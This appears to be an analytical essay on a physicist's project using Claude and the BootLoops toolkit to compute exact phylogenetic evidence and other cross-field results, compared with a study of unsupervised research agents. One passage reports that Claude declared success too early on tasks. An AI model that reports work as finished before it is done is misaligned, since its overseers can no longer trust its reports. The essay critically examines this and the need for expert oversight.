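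For an evolutionary tree, the data are DNA sequences and the unknown quantities are the branch lengths. Biologists have estimated the average by random sampling for thirty years, and the error bars are also estimates. For example, *Deep Generative Models for Phylogenetic Inference with Complex Evolutionary Processes* (2026) estimates the same quantity in two ways with MrBayes, a standard program, and gets 9.4 and 8.9, a much larger gap than the paper's tolerance of 0.1.

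BootLoops avoids sampling by turning the average into an integral of a polynomial. In the simplest model of DNA change, all substitutions are equally likely. Let t be the length of a branch and x = e^(−4t/3), so x falls from 1 towards 0 as the branch gets longer. A base is the same at both ends of the branch with probability (1 + 3x)/4, and changes to any particular other base with probability (1 − x)/4. Schwartz assumes a distribution of branch lengths that makes every x between 0 and 1 equally likely.

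Suppose two of three bases stay the same along a single branch and the third changes to a particular other base. The evidence is the integral of (1 + 3x)²(1 − x)/64 from 0 to 1, which is exactly 9/256. A four-species tree has five branches and much longer polynomials, but the answer is still a fraction. The physics programs work here because the number of times each pattern occurs in the DNA plays the same role as certain powers in a Feynman integral.

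Schwartz worked on this project with Scott Edwards, an evolutionary biologist, and Paul Lewis, who helped develop one of the main sampling methods. UA.News reports that they found an exact tie between two possible trees for humans, chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans. Sampling could show only that the two trees were nearly tied. The usual view that chimpanzees are closer to us than gorillas are rests on far more DNA, so this result doesn't cast doubt on it.

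The tie may also be less impressive than it sounds. Schwartz explains that two trees have equal evidence if swapping the species' labels turns one tree into the other and leaves the pattern counts unchanged. If the tie arose this way, a biologist who noticed the symmetry could have proved the tie without calculating either tree's evidence.

The method gives exact answers for four or five species, but its main limitation is that the computation required rises steeply with each added species. Five species can be related in 15 ways if we ignore where the tree's root is, and ten species in more than two million. The exact fractions also require simple models of DNA change and the convenient assumption about branch lengths. For more realistic models, the toolkit gives proven bounds, which sometimes can't distinguish between two trees. The method's most practical use may be to test sampling programs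 on small trees where we know the right answer.

Evolutionary biology lacked an exact calculation, but the neighbouring field of algebraic statistics had most of what was needed for one. Algebraic statisticians study models that can be written as polynomials. Bernd Sturmfels and Seth Sullivant had described evolutionary trees this way by 2005, and in 2009 Sturmfels and two colleagues computed similar integrals exactly for small models. Schwartz cites both papers. An algebraic statistician working with Edwards or Lewis could probably have done the project without any collider physics, though perhaps more slowly.

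### A shrug from an ecologist

Unlike the models that worked on Erdős problems, Claude had to find its own questions. Schwartz found that the results were often correct but unremarkable. According to NDTV Profit, an ecologist predicted that one result would "be met with a shrug", then helped turn it into a better model.

Schwartz also reported that Claude declared success too early, misjudged how long tasks would take, and worked through long calculations when it could have written a faster program. He concluded that it can't be trusted to judge what is interesting. These faults matter less in particle physics, where he can recognise them, but he admits that in unfamiliar fields he tends to agree with whatever Claude tells him.

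This makes the coauthors important, but they did not work on every manuscript. Schwartz's technical paper cites 17 finished manuscripts from the project. He is the sole author of 11, including those on Medicare, the ozone standard, clinical trials, disputed authorship and the Voynich manuscript, a medieval book in an undeciphered script. He thanks 23 people for advice and collaboration, so specialists may have helped with some of these. But 36 manuscripts in three months is almost three a week, which leaves one person little time to learn what matters in each field.

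The scientists mentioned by UA.News warned that BootLoops needs substantial human oversight and expert evaluation. The article adds that BootLoops tends to rely on older, frequently cited research. Claude could therefore improve on a practice that the field has already abandoned, or miss the obscure papers where undiscovered public knowledge is most likely to be found. The Medicare method, first published in 1958, suggests that old work can still be useful, but that method was not obscure.

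Peer review should help show which results matter. A referee can check many of the numbers by rerunning the programs, but someone from the field where the method is being applied has to decide whether the work answers a worthwhile question. In October, Schwartz cited the 17 manuscripts as companion papers on the project's website, not as journal articles. Anthropic funded the work, although he says it did not endorse the results.

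### Agents without expert steering

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents that worked without this kind of help. They took research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave them to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. A run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol turned out much the same.

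Expert steering may well have helped, but the two projects differed in too many other ways to conclude that it made the difference. Schwartz looked for problems that suited Claude, while Kirgis and colleagues started from questions that people had chosen. An exact calculation usually has a clear end point, whereas open-ended AI research requires repeated decisions about which experiment to run next. Schwartz also had a growing toolkit and, at least for writing his paper, a more recent model, Claude Fable 5.1.

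The standards also differed. Kirgis and colleagues report a verdict from people who had worked on the same questions. Schwartz and his coauthors decided for themselves which of about 400 candidates were worth writing up, and chose 36. If the original NeurIPS authors had reviewed all 400, they might have rejected most of them.

A controlled comparison would take a random sample of the candidate problems and give each one to the same model twice, once with a specialist's guidance and once without. Other specialists would judge the papers without knowing which ones had a specialist's guidance. The candidates already exist, so the comparison would mainly require specialists' time.

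### The model or the team

Schwartz, Claude and the coauthors improved on the usual practice in several fields. For small trees, they can compute exactly what biologists had estimated, and they reported an answer to an 87-year-old open question about random walks. The team probably did exceed the specialists in those fields on these particular calculations.

The evidence for Claude alone is weaker. Its most distinctive contribution was noticing that a method from one field might apply to a problem in another, which is close to what Patel said models weren't doing. But Claude was looking for places to use tools it already had, at the request of a physicist who expected to find some. That is easier than starting with a field's most important problem and searching every other field for a solution.

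Nobody gave people the same task, either. The fairest comparison would be with applied mathematicians and statisticians, who often carry methods between fields in their work. Researchers could give a few of them the same papers from ecology, health policy and solar physics, and ask which calculations they could improve. They would probably suggest far fewer than 400. Ecologists and health economists could then judge whether those suggestions were more useful than Claude's best.
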